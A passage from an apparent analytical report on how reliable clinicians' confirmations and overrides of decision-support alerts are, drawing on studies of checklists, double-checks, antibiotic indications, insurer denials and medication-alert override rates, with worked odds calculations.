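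Agreement varies widely across other studies of pancreatic cancer. *Treating a systemic disease as a local one* cites a study in which eight radiologists classified 110 tumours and all agreed on only 30%. *CT-based vascular invasion in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports much better agreement, with a kappa of 0.8 for veins and 0.6 for arteries. Differences between the patients may explain part of this variation. Only 15% of the patients in the second study had visible vessel involvement on CT, while Wittel and colleagues studied borderline and advanced tumours.

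Readers who agree about a scan can still be wrong. In the same study with a kappa of 0.8 for veins, CT identified only 31% of the cases in which surgeons found vein invasion during the operation. A second reader of the same scan could not be expected to find invasion that it does not show.

However, a better view of the anatomy can help. *Assessment of Arterial Involvement in Pancreatic Cancer* cites evidence that images reconstructed at right angles to the artery revealed 74% of the tumours that wrapped more than halfway around it, compared with 47% to 58% for standard views. For a criterion like this, the link beside the attestation question should open the right scan in the right view.

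### What reviewers catch in radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy departments already have a second person check each plan, but these reviewers miss many errors. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites one study in which physicists found 67% of 113 errors and another in which they found 63%. In the second study, physicists' review and other checks, including reviews by doctors and therapists and measurements of the radiation beam, together caught 97%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which doctors meeting to review colleagues' plans missed 45% of simulated errors.

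Reviewers find some kinds of error much more easily than others. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five physicists 20 automatically generated prostate cancer plans, some with deliberate errors. The paper reports a detection rate of 80% for wrong prescriptions, which appear as a wrong number on the page, but its counts suggest about 70% (four of five physicists in the first phase and three of five in the second). Nobody flagged a correct prescription as wrong.

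Four plans used a 3 mm safety margin around the target, when the margin should have been 4 to 6 mm depending on the direction and the tissue. Two physicists did not comment on margins, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 correct plans, so at best four in ten of their warnings were right.

People who checked the margins either measured them on screen or recreated them in other software. They said that measuring was difficult because margins are three-dimensional and some structures are small, and that recreated margins differed slightly from the originals. A doctor who measures the gap between a tumour and an airway faces similar problems. Court and colleagues also put "NonStandardMargin" in the labels of some faulty plans, but this did not help.

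A reviewer can also notice an error and still approve the result. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a radiation therapist pointed out aloud every error planted in a set of CT scans, then got distracted and approved all the scans, so the log would have shown only the approvals.

### When a second reading is worth more than a signature

If experts' measurements vary, one doctor's "yes" is an uncertain opinion, and a hospital can estimate how uncertain. Suppose doctors' readings are normally distributed around the true gap with a standard deviation of 2 mm, so that about two thirds fall within 2 mm of it. The table shows how often a tumour would pass the 2 cm limit under three policies, assuming the readers' errors are independent.

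| True gap | One reader says yes | Two readers both say yes | Average of two readings exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 cm (should fail) | 16% | 3% | 8% |
| 2.2 cm (should pass) | 84% | 71% | 92% |
| 3.0 cm (should pass) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A signature identifies the first reader but does not change the 16%. Requiring two doctors to say yes prevents most wrong approvals but rejects more patients who should pass. Averaging the doctors' measurements reduces both kinds of error, but requires them to record distances instead of yes or no.

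A second reader helps less if both readers make the same mistakes, such as using the same outdated scan or leaving out the bronchi to the lobes. The second reader should therefore measure the gap without seeing the first result, and both need the same written definition of the airways.

The engine could request a second reading only when the first falls between 1.7 and 2.3 cm. Reading every scan twice would waste time, since an error of a few millimetres would not change the result for a gap of 3 cm. With the same spread, a tumour with a true gap of 1.8 cm would pass on the first reading less than 1% of the time, and one with a gap of 3 cm would almost never need a second reader. The 2 mm spread is only an assumption, so the hospital would have to set this range from its own doctors' measurements.

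The engine should identify borderline cases from the numbers rather than rely on doctors to declare them. The surgeons in Wittel and colleagues' study could answer "cannot be defined" for each vessel, but in 193 of the 200 patients, at most one surgeon left a single item undecided. They usually answered even when they disagreed. Individual surgeons placed between 7% and 22% of patients in the category for questionable removal.

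Some cases will still be borderline after two readings. The engine can then report the measurements and leave the criterion undecided, and a meeting of specialists can choose the treatment. They have options besides yes or no, such as the eight-session schedule that most centres in Roesch and colleagues' survey preferred for tumours near the limit.

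## How far a clinician's recorded yes can be trusted

Near the 2 cm limit, a wrong answer may come from an honest difference in measurement. But if a tumour is 0.5 cm from a main bronchus, any trained reader who opened the scan would say no, so a recorded yes probably means that nobody looked. The value of a yes depends largely on how often clinicians record one without looking at the scan.

As before, *s* is the chance of a yes when the criterion is met, and *f* the chance of a yes when it is not. The formula for the chance that a yes is true is easier to use in the form of odds:

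odds after a yes = odds before × (*s* / *f*)

If 90% of cases meet the criterion, the odds that a case meets it are 9 to 1 before anyone answers. Suppose a clinician says yes to 98% of the cases that meet it (*s*) and 70% of those that don't. A yes then multiplies the odds by 1.4, which raises the probability that the case meets the criterion only from 0.90 to about 0.93. If the clinician says yes to just 20% of the cases that don't meet it, as in the earlier example, the multiplier is 4.9 and the probability rises to about 0.98. The table keeps *s* at 98% and also shows a criterion that only half of patients meet.

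| Chance of a yes when the criterion is unmet (*f*) | Criterion met after a yes, if 90% of cases meet it | Criterion met after a yes, if 50% of cases meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 93% | 58% |
| 20% | 98% | 83% |
| 2% | 99.8% | 98% |

An ordinary audit is a poor way to measure *f*. When 90% of cases meet the criterion, a clinician who passes 70% of the unmet cases still gives the right answer 91% of the time, and one who passes 20% is right 96% of the time. An audit of 100 charts would include only about ten unmet cases, too few to tell these clinicians apart reliably. Useful evidence on *f* has to come from settings where unmet cases are common, or where someone has planted them.

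### Answers compared with the chart

The easiest way to check a clinician's answer is to compare it with what they wrote elsewhere. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* (Tajmir, Raja and colleagues, 2017) reports such a comparison, made as part of a randomised trial at an American urgent care centre. The trial used the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which advise an X-ray only if the patient has tenderness at certain points on the bones or cannot take four steps. Clinicians in the intervention group had to enter their examination findings on a series of screens before ordering an X-ray. If the findings suggested that the X-ray would be of little use, another screen showed a message to that effect, and the clinicians could cancel the order or go ahead.

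A clinician who wanted to avoid that warning could report tenderness that the patient did not have. To look for such entries, one of the researchers compared the order screens with the clinicians' notes, using 158 randomly chosen charts. In the intervention group, the two conflicted in 1.3% of visits and matched in 10.7%. For the other 88%, the note lacked the detail needed to judge. (The paper places all 158 charts in the intervention group but also gives results for the control group, so the number behind each percentage is unclear. The 1.3% cannot be more than two visits.)

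The low rate of conflict is weak evidence that clinicians entered the truth. A conflict could appear only if the note contradicted the finding entered on the screen, and a clinician who invented tenderness to get an X-ray had no reason to write "no tenderness" afterwards. Among the few visits that the researcher could judge, about one in nine conflicted. If every unjudged visit also contained a false entry, the true rate of false entries would be 89%.

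The low rate of matches is equally weak evidence of false entry. The screens required specific findings that free-prose notes often omit. A doctor may press on an ankle bone, find it tender and write only "ankle sprain". Tajmir and colleagues therefore expected the lower match rate in the intervention group. In the control group, where clinicians did not have to fill in the extra screens, 48% of visits matched and none conflicted.

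The trial's main results also do not show whether clinicians exaggerated their findings to justify X-rays. Care followed the rules for ankle X-rays in 92.6% of intervention visits and 61.8% of control visits, yet the intervention group had more ankle X-rays (64.3% of visits against 48.9%). Exaggeration would produce this pattern, but so would worse injuries in the intervention group, where fractures were twice as common.

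Studies of antibiotic orders have had more complete charts. Many hospitals require a reason for each antibiotic. At the Cleveland Clinic's hospitals, prescribers cannot order an antibiotic to treat an infection without choosing the infection's source, such as respiratory or urinary. For *Evaluation of antimicrobial orders with expanded indication for use* (Carlone, Wesolowski and colleagues, 2026), two pharmacists independently compared 500 randomly selected orders with the charts. The source matched in 475, or 95%. Of the other 25 orders, 17 gave a different source from the chart, 5 had no evidence of infection in the chart, and 3 had no source documented by the prescriber.

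This 95% is more reassuring than it would be for a yes/no criterion that most patients meet. The most common source, respiratory, accounted for only 23% of the Cleveland orders, so prescribers could not have reached 95% by always choosing the same option. They also had little to gain from a false answer, since any source would let the order through. The researchers excluded order sets in which the software had preselected the source.

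Agreement has been lower elsewhere. Carlone and colleagues cite a review of 14 studies in which median agreement was 78%, and *Unraveling indications for discharge antibiotics* gives a range of 74% to 95% for required entries on hospital orders. All these figures compare one piece of documentation with another, so if a doctor wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and records it in both places, the entries still count as agreeing.

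Some hospitals hold back certain antibiotics until a specialist approves them, which gives the doctor a reason to describe the patient in a way that favors approval. *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Paris and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2006) compared telephone requests for restricted antibiotics with the patients' records. It found at least one clinically important inaccuracy in 39% of calls (95% confidence interval 31% to 48%).

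The share of individual facts that were wrong could be much lower than 39%, because small error rates add up, as they do with undecided criteria. A 5% chance of error in each of ten facts would give about a 40% chance of at least one error. A rule with many attested criteria has the same problem, since one false answer may be enough to make the result wrong. The 39% figure also doesn't separate slips from deliberate distortion. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of communication errors during calls to an antimicrobial stewardship program* (2008), a follow-up study linked inaccurate or incomplete information to errors in the treatment the specialists recommended.

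### Answers compared with what observers saw

Watching people work gives a much better estimate of *f*, because an observer can tell when a step did not happen. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has a sign-in before anaesthesia, a time-out before the first cut, and a sign-out before the patient leaves the room. Staff are supposed to say each item aloud so that everyone can hear it and object. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the electronic record of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with video and sound from the operating theatre.

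| Part of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items said aloud at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (15 items) | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out (8 items) | 95% | 47% |
| Sign-out (5 items) | 92% | 57% |
| Overall | 89% | 47% |

These figures set a lower bound on *f*. Staff left 53% of the items unspoken in the time-out. Even if they ticked all of the 47% that were spoken, their other ticks, equal to 48% of all items, must have been for unspoken ones. Staff therefore ticked at least nine in ten of the unspoken items.

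A similar calculation is possible for a whole step, the sign-out. It took place in 36 of the 45 operations but was recorded in 42 (93%). At least six of the nine operations without a sign-out therefore had one on record, which makes *f* at least 67%, though nine operations are very few. At most 36 of the 42 recorded sign-outs (86%) were genuine. A reader who ignored the records and assumed that every operation had a sign-out would have been right 80% of the time.

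Staff may have checked items that they didn't say aloud. A nurse can see that the patient is in the right position without announcing it, and the team almost certainly had the right patient in every case. The ticks are poor evidence that the team held the conversation the checklist requires, but the study didn't test whether the ticked items were true. Staff had also consented to the recording, so their usual practice may have been worse.

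*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a similar comparison by a Belgian team, covering 212 blood vessel procedures, which also found a gap between reported and observed use of the time-out. Turley and Brindle point out that the person reporting compliance usually belongs to the surgical team and may be under pressure to report that it was good. Surgeons with more experience of the procedure were less likely to complete the checklist.

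A team can miss errors even when it reads out the whole checklist. At a children's surgery department in Germany, two senior surgeons secretly planted one error in each of 120 time-outs, such as a wrong name, side or allergy. They covered every item and, before the operation began, corrected any error that nobody had challenged. Their teams spoke up about only 65 of the 120 errors (54%), catching 77% of errors in the patient's sex but 30% of errors in age. A record would truthfully have shown all 120 time-outs as complete, although nobody had challenged 46% of the errors.

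Some people in the room may have noticed an error and kept quiet. Anaesthetists made 64% of the corrections, trainee surgeons 6% and medical students 1%. Silence counts as agreement in a time-out, and a student may find it hard to contradict the surgeon in charge.

Many hospitals require a second signature to guard against one person's error. Before a nurse gives certain medicines, another nurse must check the drug and dose independently, without hearing the first nurse's conclusion. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse had told the second what to expect.

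Under the odds formula, a second yes adds evidence only to the extent that the second checker judges independently. If two independent checkers each say yes to 98% of correct doses and 20% of wrong ones, each yes multiplies the odds that the dose is correct by 4.9, and together they raise a starting probability of 0.90 to about 0.995. If the second checker simply repeats the first one's answer, the second yes leaves the odds unchanged and the probability stays at about 0.978.

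The observations, from a children's hospital in Sydney, are consistent with this. Where the hospital required a double-check, observers found 72 medication errors per 100 doses when nurses did one and 71 when they did not, excluding timing errors. Where a double-check was optional, the rates were 29 per 100 doses with one and 37 without. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for these checks, so a check may work better when someone has a doubt to resolve. However, the nurses were not assigned to the two groups at random, and there were too few independent checks to show how well those work.

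### Denials signed in seconds

The time a person spends on a confirmation can show that they did not check properly. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that software at Cigna, a large US health insurer, compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company would pay for under that diagnosis. When a test or treatment did not match the diagnosis, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds.

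Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures can have added very little to the software's result. A doctor who signs every denial in a batch is equally likely to sign a right one and a wrong one, so the multiplier is 1. But we cannot tell from the speed alone how many of the denials were wrong. If the software had correctly found that a claim did not meet the company's rules, the denial was correct under those rules whether or not a doctor read the file. Still, the signature implied a medical judgement, and the patient could not know how long that judgement had taken.

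### Why people confirm without checking

Lack of time is the most obvious cause. In the Sydney hospital, each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time spent finding a free colleague. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing and interviewing staff on children's wards, attributes the lack of independent checks partly to a shortage of people and time, and describes the resulting checks as "performative at best".

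But finding out the answer to a question can take much longer than giving it. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies of software that asks prescribers what a drug is for. In one study, prescribers said that a three-step question about antibiotics took them no more than about 20 extra seconds, and called it a minor nuisance or occasionally burdensome. They already knew why they were prescribing the drug. The airway question in the lung rule is just as quick to answer, but finding the answer means opening a scan and measuring. The time pressure is therefore greatest when the clinician does not already know the answer.

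Repetition can lead people to skip a check even when they have time for it. One nurse in the study of children's wards saw no need to go through the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is usually true, but the check matters when it isn't, for example because the patient's weight or the strength of the syringe has changed. A clinician who has answered the airway question for fifty patients without meeting a central tumour may likewise start to answer yes without checking.

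Clinicians may answer inaccurately when something they want depends on the answer. Some clinicians in the Medicare imaging project learned which box would get them the scan, and Feather and colleagues describe similar behaviour with antibiotics. In one hospital system, prescribers typed nonsense into the reason box to get past the approval process, and senior staff sometimes pressed junior doctors to use such workarounds. Prescribers also said that nobody monitored the reasons they selected.

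Another study in that review shows that a record can look better while being less accurate. Prescribers could choose a reason for each drug from a list or type their own. Listed reasons were appropriate for the drug 94.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for typed ones, but the odds that a listed reason matched the patient's actual condition were only a quarter of the odds for a typed one. Some prescribers may have picked the nearest acceptable option from the list, although those who typed a reason may also have been unusually careful.

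Incentives can change what clinicians record without anyone lying. In May 1998, the rate of hospital-acquired infections at the University of Virginia's hospital rose by about 30%. Calfee, Brooks and colleagues investigated and found no real outbreak (*A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections*, 2003). The increase began in the same month and on the same wards as a programme to control antibiotics. Calfee explained in Hospital Infection Control (*Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak*, 2000) that doctors now had to document an infection to justify the drugs. Previously, they could give antibiotics to patients with a fever and no clear diagnosis without calling it pneumonia. Reported infections with no identified germ roughly doubled.

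Calfee said that about half of the 30% arose because the hospital was admitting fewer patients for shorter stays, which made the same number of infections look like a higher rate. The rest is still a substantial effect of this change on a statistic that hospitals use to detect real outbreaks. Requiring doctors to attest to a vague criterion, such as "severe" kidney failure, could lower the threshold in the same way, and the doctors might sincerely defend every answer.

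Some answers are false because the person at the screen does not know the fact and has no way to say so. Feather and colleagues report that junior doctors often copy orders for hospital patients without knowing what each drug is for. A mandatory question then forces them to guess. In the Copenhagen operating theatre, one nurse was responsible for ticking all 28 items, including those that only the anaesthetist could vouch for. In 14 of the 45 operations, the record of the sign-in had large gaps, mostly in the anaesthetic items. The item on the risk of inhaling stomach contents was unticked in all 14 and ticked in all of the other 31. Some nurses may have left blank what they could not confirm, while others ticked it on a colleague's behalf. If so, the less complete records more accurately reflected what the nurses could confirm, although an audit of completion would have marked them down.

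These causes can occur together, and a prefilled yes can worsen any of them because it is the easiest answer to give. They need different remedies, since more time will not help a clinician who has a reason to exaggerate, nor will an audit help one who had no way to know the answer.

### Why most confirmations are still true

All this arguably matters less than it seems, because clinicians do not choose patients at random. A doctor who orders stereotactic radiotherapy has usually seen the scan or read the report, and would not have considered the treatment for a tumour wrapped around the windpipe. Most patients who reach the question therefore meet the criterion, and most recorded yeses are true, even those from clinicians who did not check again.

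A hospital in St Louis had required specialists to approve certain antibiotics in advance, but in 2019 it began letting any prescriber start them for up to 24 hours without approval. *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* (Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) found that 72% of the 43 orders that ended within the 24 hours met the hospital's criteria, as did all 34 that a specialist later continued. Together, that is about 84% of the orders that prescribers started on their own. The study found no sign that teams were misusing the 24-hour allowance to get extra doses. Prescribers knew that the antibiotic team would review every order within a day, so the result does not show what they would have done unobserved.

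However, a high share of true answers is not a reason to ask the question. Consider 1,000 patients, of whom 900 meet the criterion and 100 do not, and clinicians who say yes to 98% of those who meet it. They will wrongly turn away 18 suitable patients. The benefit depends entirely on *f*:

| Chance of a yes when the criterion is unmet (*f*) | Unsuitable patients stopped | Suitable patients turned away | Share of yes answers that are true |
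|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 18 | 98% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 93% |
| 98% | 2 | 18 | 90% |

In the last row, nine in ten confirmations are true, but asking the question excludes nine suitable patients for every unsuitable one. In the middle row, the answer depends on the relative harm of the two errors, as in the earlier comparison of policies.

A stronger defence is that a question can change what doctors do before they answer it. A doctor who knows that the form will require a distance may measure the tumour earlier, or not order the treatment at all. If the treatment is never ordered, the prompt never appears, so a study of the answers will miss that patient. Six of the eight studies of appropriate prescribing in Feather and colleagues' review reported an improvement after the software began asking for a reason or suggesting drugs to match one. The largest improvement came with an approval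 system that required prescribers to select a reason. The share of patients who received either of two antibiotics inappropriately fell from 50% to 27%, although the study had no control group.

Part of such an improvement may come only from changes in the records. The studies generally judged whether a drug suited the recorded reason, so a prescriber could improve the score by changing the reason and keeping the drug. For the lung rule, a hospital could avoid this problem by having someone who hasn't seen the answers measure the distance on a sample of scans from before and after the question was introduced. If fewer patients with central tumours were getting the treatment afterwards, the question would be doing some good even if many of the recorded yeses were careless.

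## How often clinicians override decision support, and whether they are right

Researchers have to compare clinicians' answers with charts or watch them work to find out how often they confirm something false. Overrides are easier to count because the software logs them. Most counts come from medication alerts, and doctors at some hospitals override more than nine in ten alerts. Whether that is a problem depends on how many of those overrides were wrong.

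### What the override rate counts

The override rate is usually the number of alerts that clinicians override, divided by the number that the software shows. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, calculated it for two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. The software showed 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Dividing by the number of medicines ordered gives a different picture:

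| | Outpatients | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines ordered | 4,251,481 | 862,829 |
| Alerts shown | 1,652,434 | 2,794,296 |
| Share of alerts overridden | 97.8% | 93.6% |
| Overrides per 100 medicines ordered | 38 | 303 |
| Alerts not overridden per 100 medicines ordered | 0.8 | 21 |

Outpatient doctors overrode a slightly larger share of their alerts, but inpatient doctors dismissed about eight times as many for each medicine they ordered. One decision can also produce several alerts. For example, a doctor who orders a 9 mg dose of the blood thinner warfarin as tablets of different strengths may get several duplicate-drug warnings. Duplicate-drug warnings accounted for 80% of all alerts at these hospitals.

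The same patient can also generate many alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of 11.1 each. If a patient with an old record of a morphine allergy now takes morphine safely, each new order can trigger the same alert, so one sound judgement can be counted as many overrides.

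The override rate also depends on how forcefully the software interrupts. An interruptive alert requires a response before the clinician can continue, while a passive alert only displays a message. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a specialist hospital in Shanghai with three levels of alert. Doctors can ignore a reminder, must revise the prescription or give a reason after a warning, and must revise it after a mandatory alert. The share of prescriptions not issued was 1% for those with reminders, 54% for those with warnings and 97% for those with mandatory alerts. The levels cover different rules, so interruption may not explain the whole difference. Still, a single rate for all three would depend heavily on how many alerts the hospital assigned to each level.

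Logs can also record an override as compliance. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 passive alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. According to the log, doctors had overridden 200 and followed 182. The researchers also counted an override if a doctor dropped the order but prescribed the same thing to the same patient within 48 hours. That brought the total to 355, so doctors had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as followed.

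Clicking "accept" does not always lead to action either. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Accepting the alert put the recommended orders in a "shopping cart", and the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors placed an order for the recommended blood test after 28.2% of alerts but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed order for the test. But some doctors acted on the advice later, outside the alert. Doctors who saw the alerts placed and signed recommended orders more often than doctors who did not see them (49.9% against 34.6%), an effect that the override rate does not capture.

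A useful report therefore needs more than one measure of how clinicians respond to alerts. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, which describes a test of an opioid overdose alert, includes acceptance per alert, acceptance per patient, and the share of orders that doctors delete after clicking "Accept".

### Rates by type of alert

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers in the individual studies considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The table gives the ranges for each type of alert, taken from the review's list of individual results.

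| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides considered appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

(The review's abstract gives some different limits. For example, it says that up to 95% of interaction overrides were appropriate, but in the list of results 95% appears only as an override rate.)

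Overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were mostly justified, so Poly and colleagues recommend revising those alerts first. The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate varies too widely to support any general conclusion. In two intensive care studies that began in 2016, reviewers considered these overrides appropriate 0% of the time in one and 82% in the other. Each study developed its own criteria, so some of the difference probably comes from the reviewers rather than the prescribers.

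Newer figures vary just as much. Several of the lower rates come from alerts that appear rarely or use more information about the patient. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested MedGuard, a machine-learning system, in a Taiwanese hospital's outpatient clinics. MedGuard flags a medicine when none of the patient's recorded diagnoses would explain it, and suggests diagnoses to add. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs.

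| Source | Alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masud and colleagues | 101,492 drug allergy alerts, 2023 | 98.9% overridden |
| Samal and colleagues | 1,243 alerts on blood pressure and kidney disease, 2021–2022 | 59.6% overridden, 14.6% deferred |
| Tang and colleagues | 123,914 flagged prescriptions, 2024 | 55% issued unchanged |
| Liu and colleagues | 10,006 prescriptions flagged by machine learning, 2023 | 43% rejected |
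| *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* | 2,361 gene-based painkiller alerts, 2020–2024 | 37% overridden |

MedGuard flagged only 2.28% of prescriptions, so doctors saw few alerts, but its acceptance rate still fell from 72% to 51% during the year. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, suggest that doctors learned to avoid the obvious problems, which left harder cases. The novelty may also have worn off, and more doctors joined during the year. The acceptance rate also depends on the denominator, because doctors accepted at least one suggestion on 57% of flagged prescriptions but only 46% of all suggestions. An earlier study of MedGuard reported 49% acceptance, but it counted acknowledging an alert as acceptance, and only about 14% of alerts led to a changed prescription.

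In the study of gene-based alerts, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had already taken such a painkiller, compared with 4% for other patients. They may reasonably have trusted a patient's experience with the drug, though past tolerance does not rule out later harm.

### Why a high override rate can be correct

If a share *p* of alerts is clinically relevant, meaning that the clinician should change the order, the ideal override rate is 1 − *p*, because a perfect clinician would follow those alerts and override the rest. When one alert in ten is relevant, a clinician who overrides only half of all alerts is making many unnecessary changes.

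In Park and colleagues' study, 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant, so the ideal override rate was 92.7%. The actual rate was 92.9%, but the doctors' decisions were much further from ideal than this suggests:

| | Followed | Overridden | Response unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alerts | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%). The total still came out close to the ideal because they also followed some irrelevant ones. Let *m* be the share of relevant alerts that clinicians override, and *j* the share of irrelevant ones. The override rate is then

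*pm* + (1 − *p*)*j*.

When *p* is small, *m* has little effect on the total. A doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts unread would have an override rate of 100%, only 7.3 percentage points above the ideal.

The 7.3% applies to an unusual group of alerts. Park and colleagues chose the 20 medicines whose alerts doctors overrode most often, expecting them to be less relevant, and left out drug interactions. They counted an alert as relevant only if it suited the patient and helped the doctor prescribe. The reviewers agreed only moderately on relevance (kappa 0.47) and less on whether the doctor had responded well (0.28). An override rate of 93% is therefore not a sensible target for a whole hospital.

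A German study found a somewhat higher share of relevant alerts. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) had pharmacists check 647 alerts at a university hospital in Erlangen, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. The content was correct in 535, but only 105 (16% of all alerts) were relevant to the patient. For example, the software correctly warned that two blood pressure drugs, candesartan and spironolactone, can raise potassium when taken together, but the pharmacists considered the warning irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. By this standard, the ideal override rate would be about 84%, though a doctor might still want the warning as a reminder to test potassium again later.

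The ideal override rate also varies within a hospital. In Erlangen, the share of correct alerts that were relevant ranged from 9% to 41% between departments. A single target for every department would encourage some doctors to follow bad advice and let others ignore good advice. The override rate also leaves out problems that never trigger an alert. Of the 244 interventions that pharmacists in Erlangen made on ward rounds, 158 did not come from the software.

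The same reasoning applies to machine learning. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that 25% of a model's weakest alerts and 66% of its stronger ones were true, so the ideal override rates would be 75% and 34%. The paper compares its results with published override rates by assuming that those rates approximate the share of false alerts. This is risky because, under that assumption, more than half of the relevant alerts in the Seoul data would count as false.

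Hospitals may also judge alerts by a fixed acceptance rate. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital. A member of the information systems team said that an alert was "a really good" one if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. A 20% acceptance rate would be excellent if 20% of the alerts were relevant, but poor if 60% were.

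### How reviewers judged the overrides

Alsaidan and colleagues had two pharmacists review 307 overridden alerts from the Riyadh hospitals. The pharmacists first found that 80% of the alerts had appeared in line with their own rules. They then read the patients' records and considered 79.5% of the overrides appropriate. Overriding an alert that followed its rule could still be appropriate, because the rule did not account for everything about the patient.

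The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug alerts were far more common in practice. Weighting the results by the actual number of overrides of each type raises the appropriate share to about 87%. But the pharmacists considered only 62% of drug allergy overrides appropriate. If that figure held for all 11,122 drug allergy overrides, doctors made about 4,200 inappropriate ones in two and a half years. These barely affect the overall average because it covers 4.2 million overrides.

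Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found a lower override rate but much worse decisions. Their alerts concerned medicines that can be unsafe when the kidneys work poorly. Prescribers in Boston-area clinics overrode 78.2% of the 4,120 alerts, and reviewers considered only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. They judged each one in three steps:

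1. They checked whether kidney function had fallen steadily over the previous six months.
2. They looked in the notes and test results for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason.
3. They checked whether the prescriber had monitored the patient's response or tried another drug.

Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip in kidney function or a value close to the limit. The reviewers agreed closely (kappa 0.93), though they could all have been too strict.

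Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate gives a better comparison between the two studies. In Boston, prescribers wrongly overrode about 55% of all kidney alerts. This assumes the sample is representative, but it included only prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts. In Riyadh, the weighted figure is about 13% of all alerts. The Riyadh hospitals had the higher override rate but far fewer wrong overrides per alert.

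The reasons clinicians give for overrides are a poor substitute for chart review. In Riyadh, doctors chose "physician approved override" for 43% of overrides and "no overridden reason selected" for another 38%, so about four in five had no informative reason. When doctors typed their own text, 68% of the entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". In Boston, prescribers' usual reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but reviewers considered only 32% of those overrides appropriate. A patient who tolerated a drug before may no longer tolerate it if their kidney function has since declined.

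*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on overrides as a sign of what clinicians prefer. But a model trained on override logs would learn partly from considered decisions and partly from clicks that clinicians made to close a window. Chart review could help separate the two, but it would make using the logs much less convenient.

Some override reasons commit the clinician to a later action. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 drug interaction alerts overridden by clinicians with high override rates, and initially considered 338 of the overrides (68.2%) appropriate. For 121 of these, the clinician had selected "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed that clinicians ordered the test in time for only 43 (35.5%). Across all 338 overrides, clinicians had carried out the intended action in 214, or 43%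 of the original sample. Whether an override is appropriate can therefore depend on what the clinician does after the software records it.

### Alert fatigue

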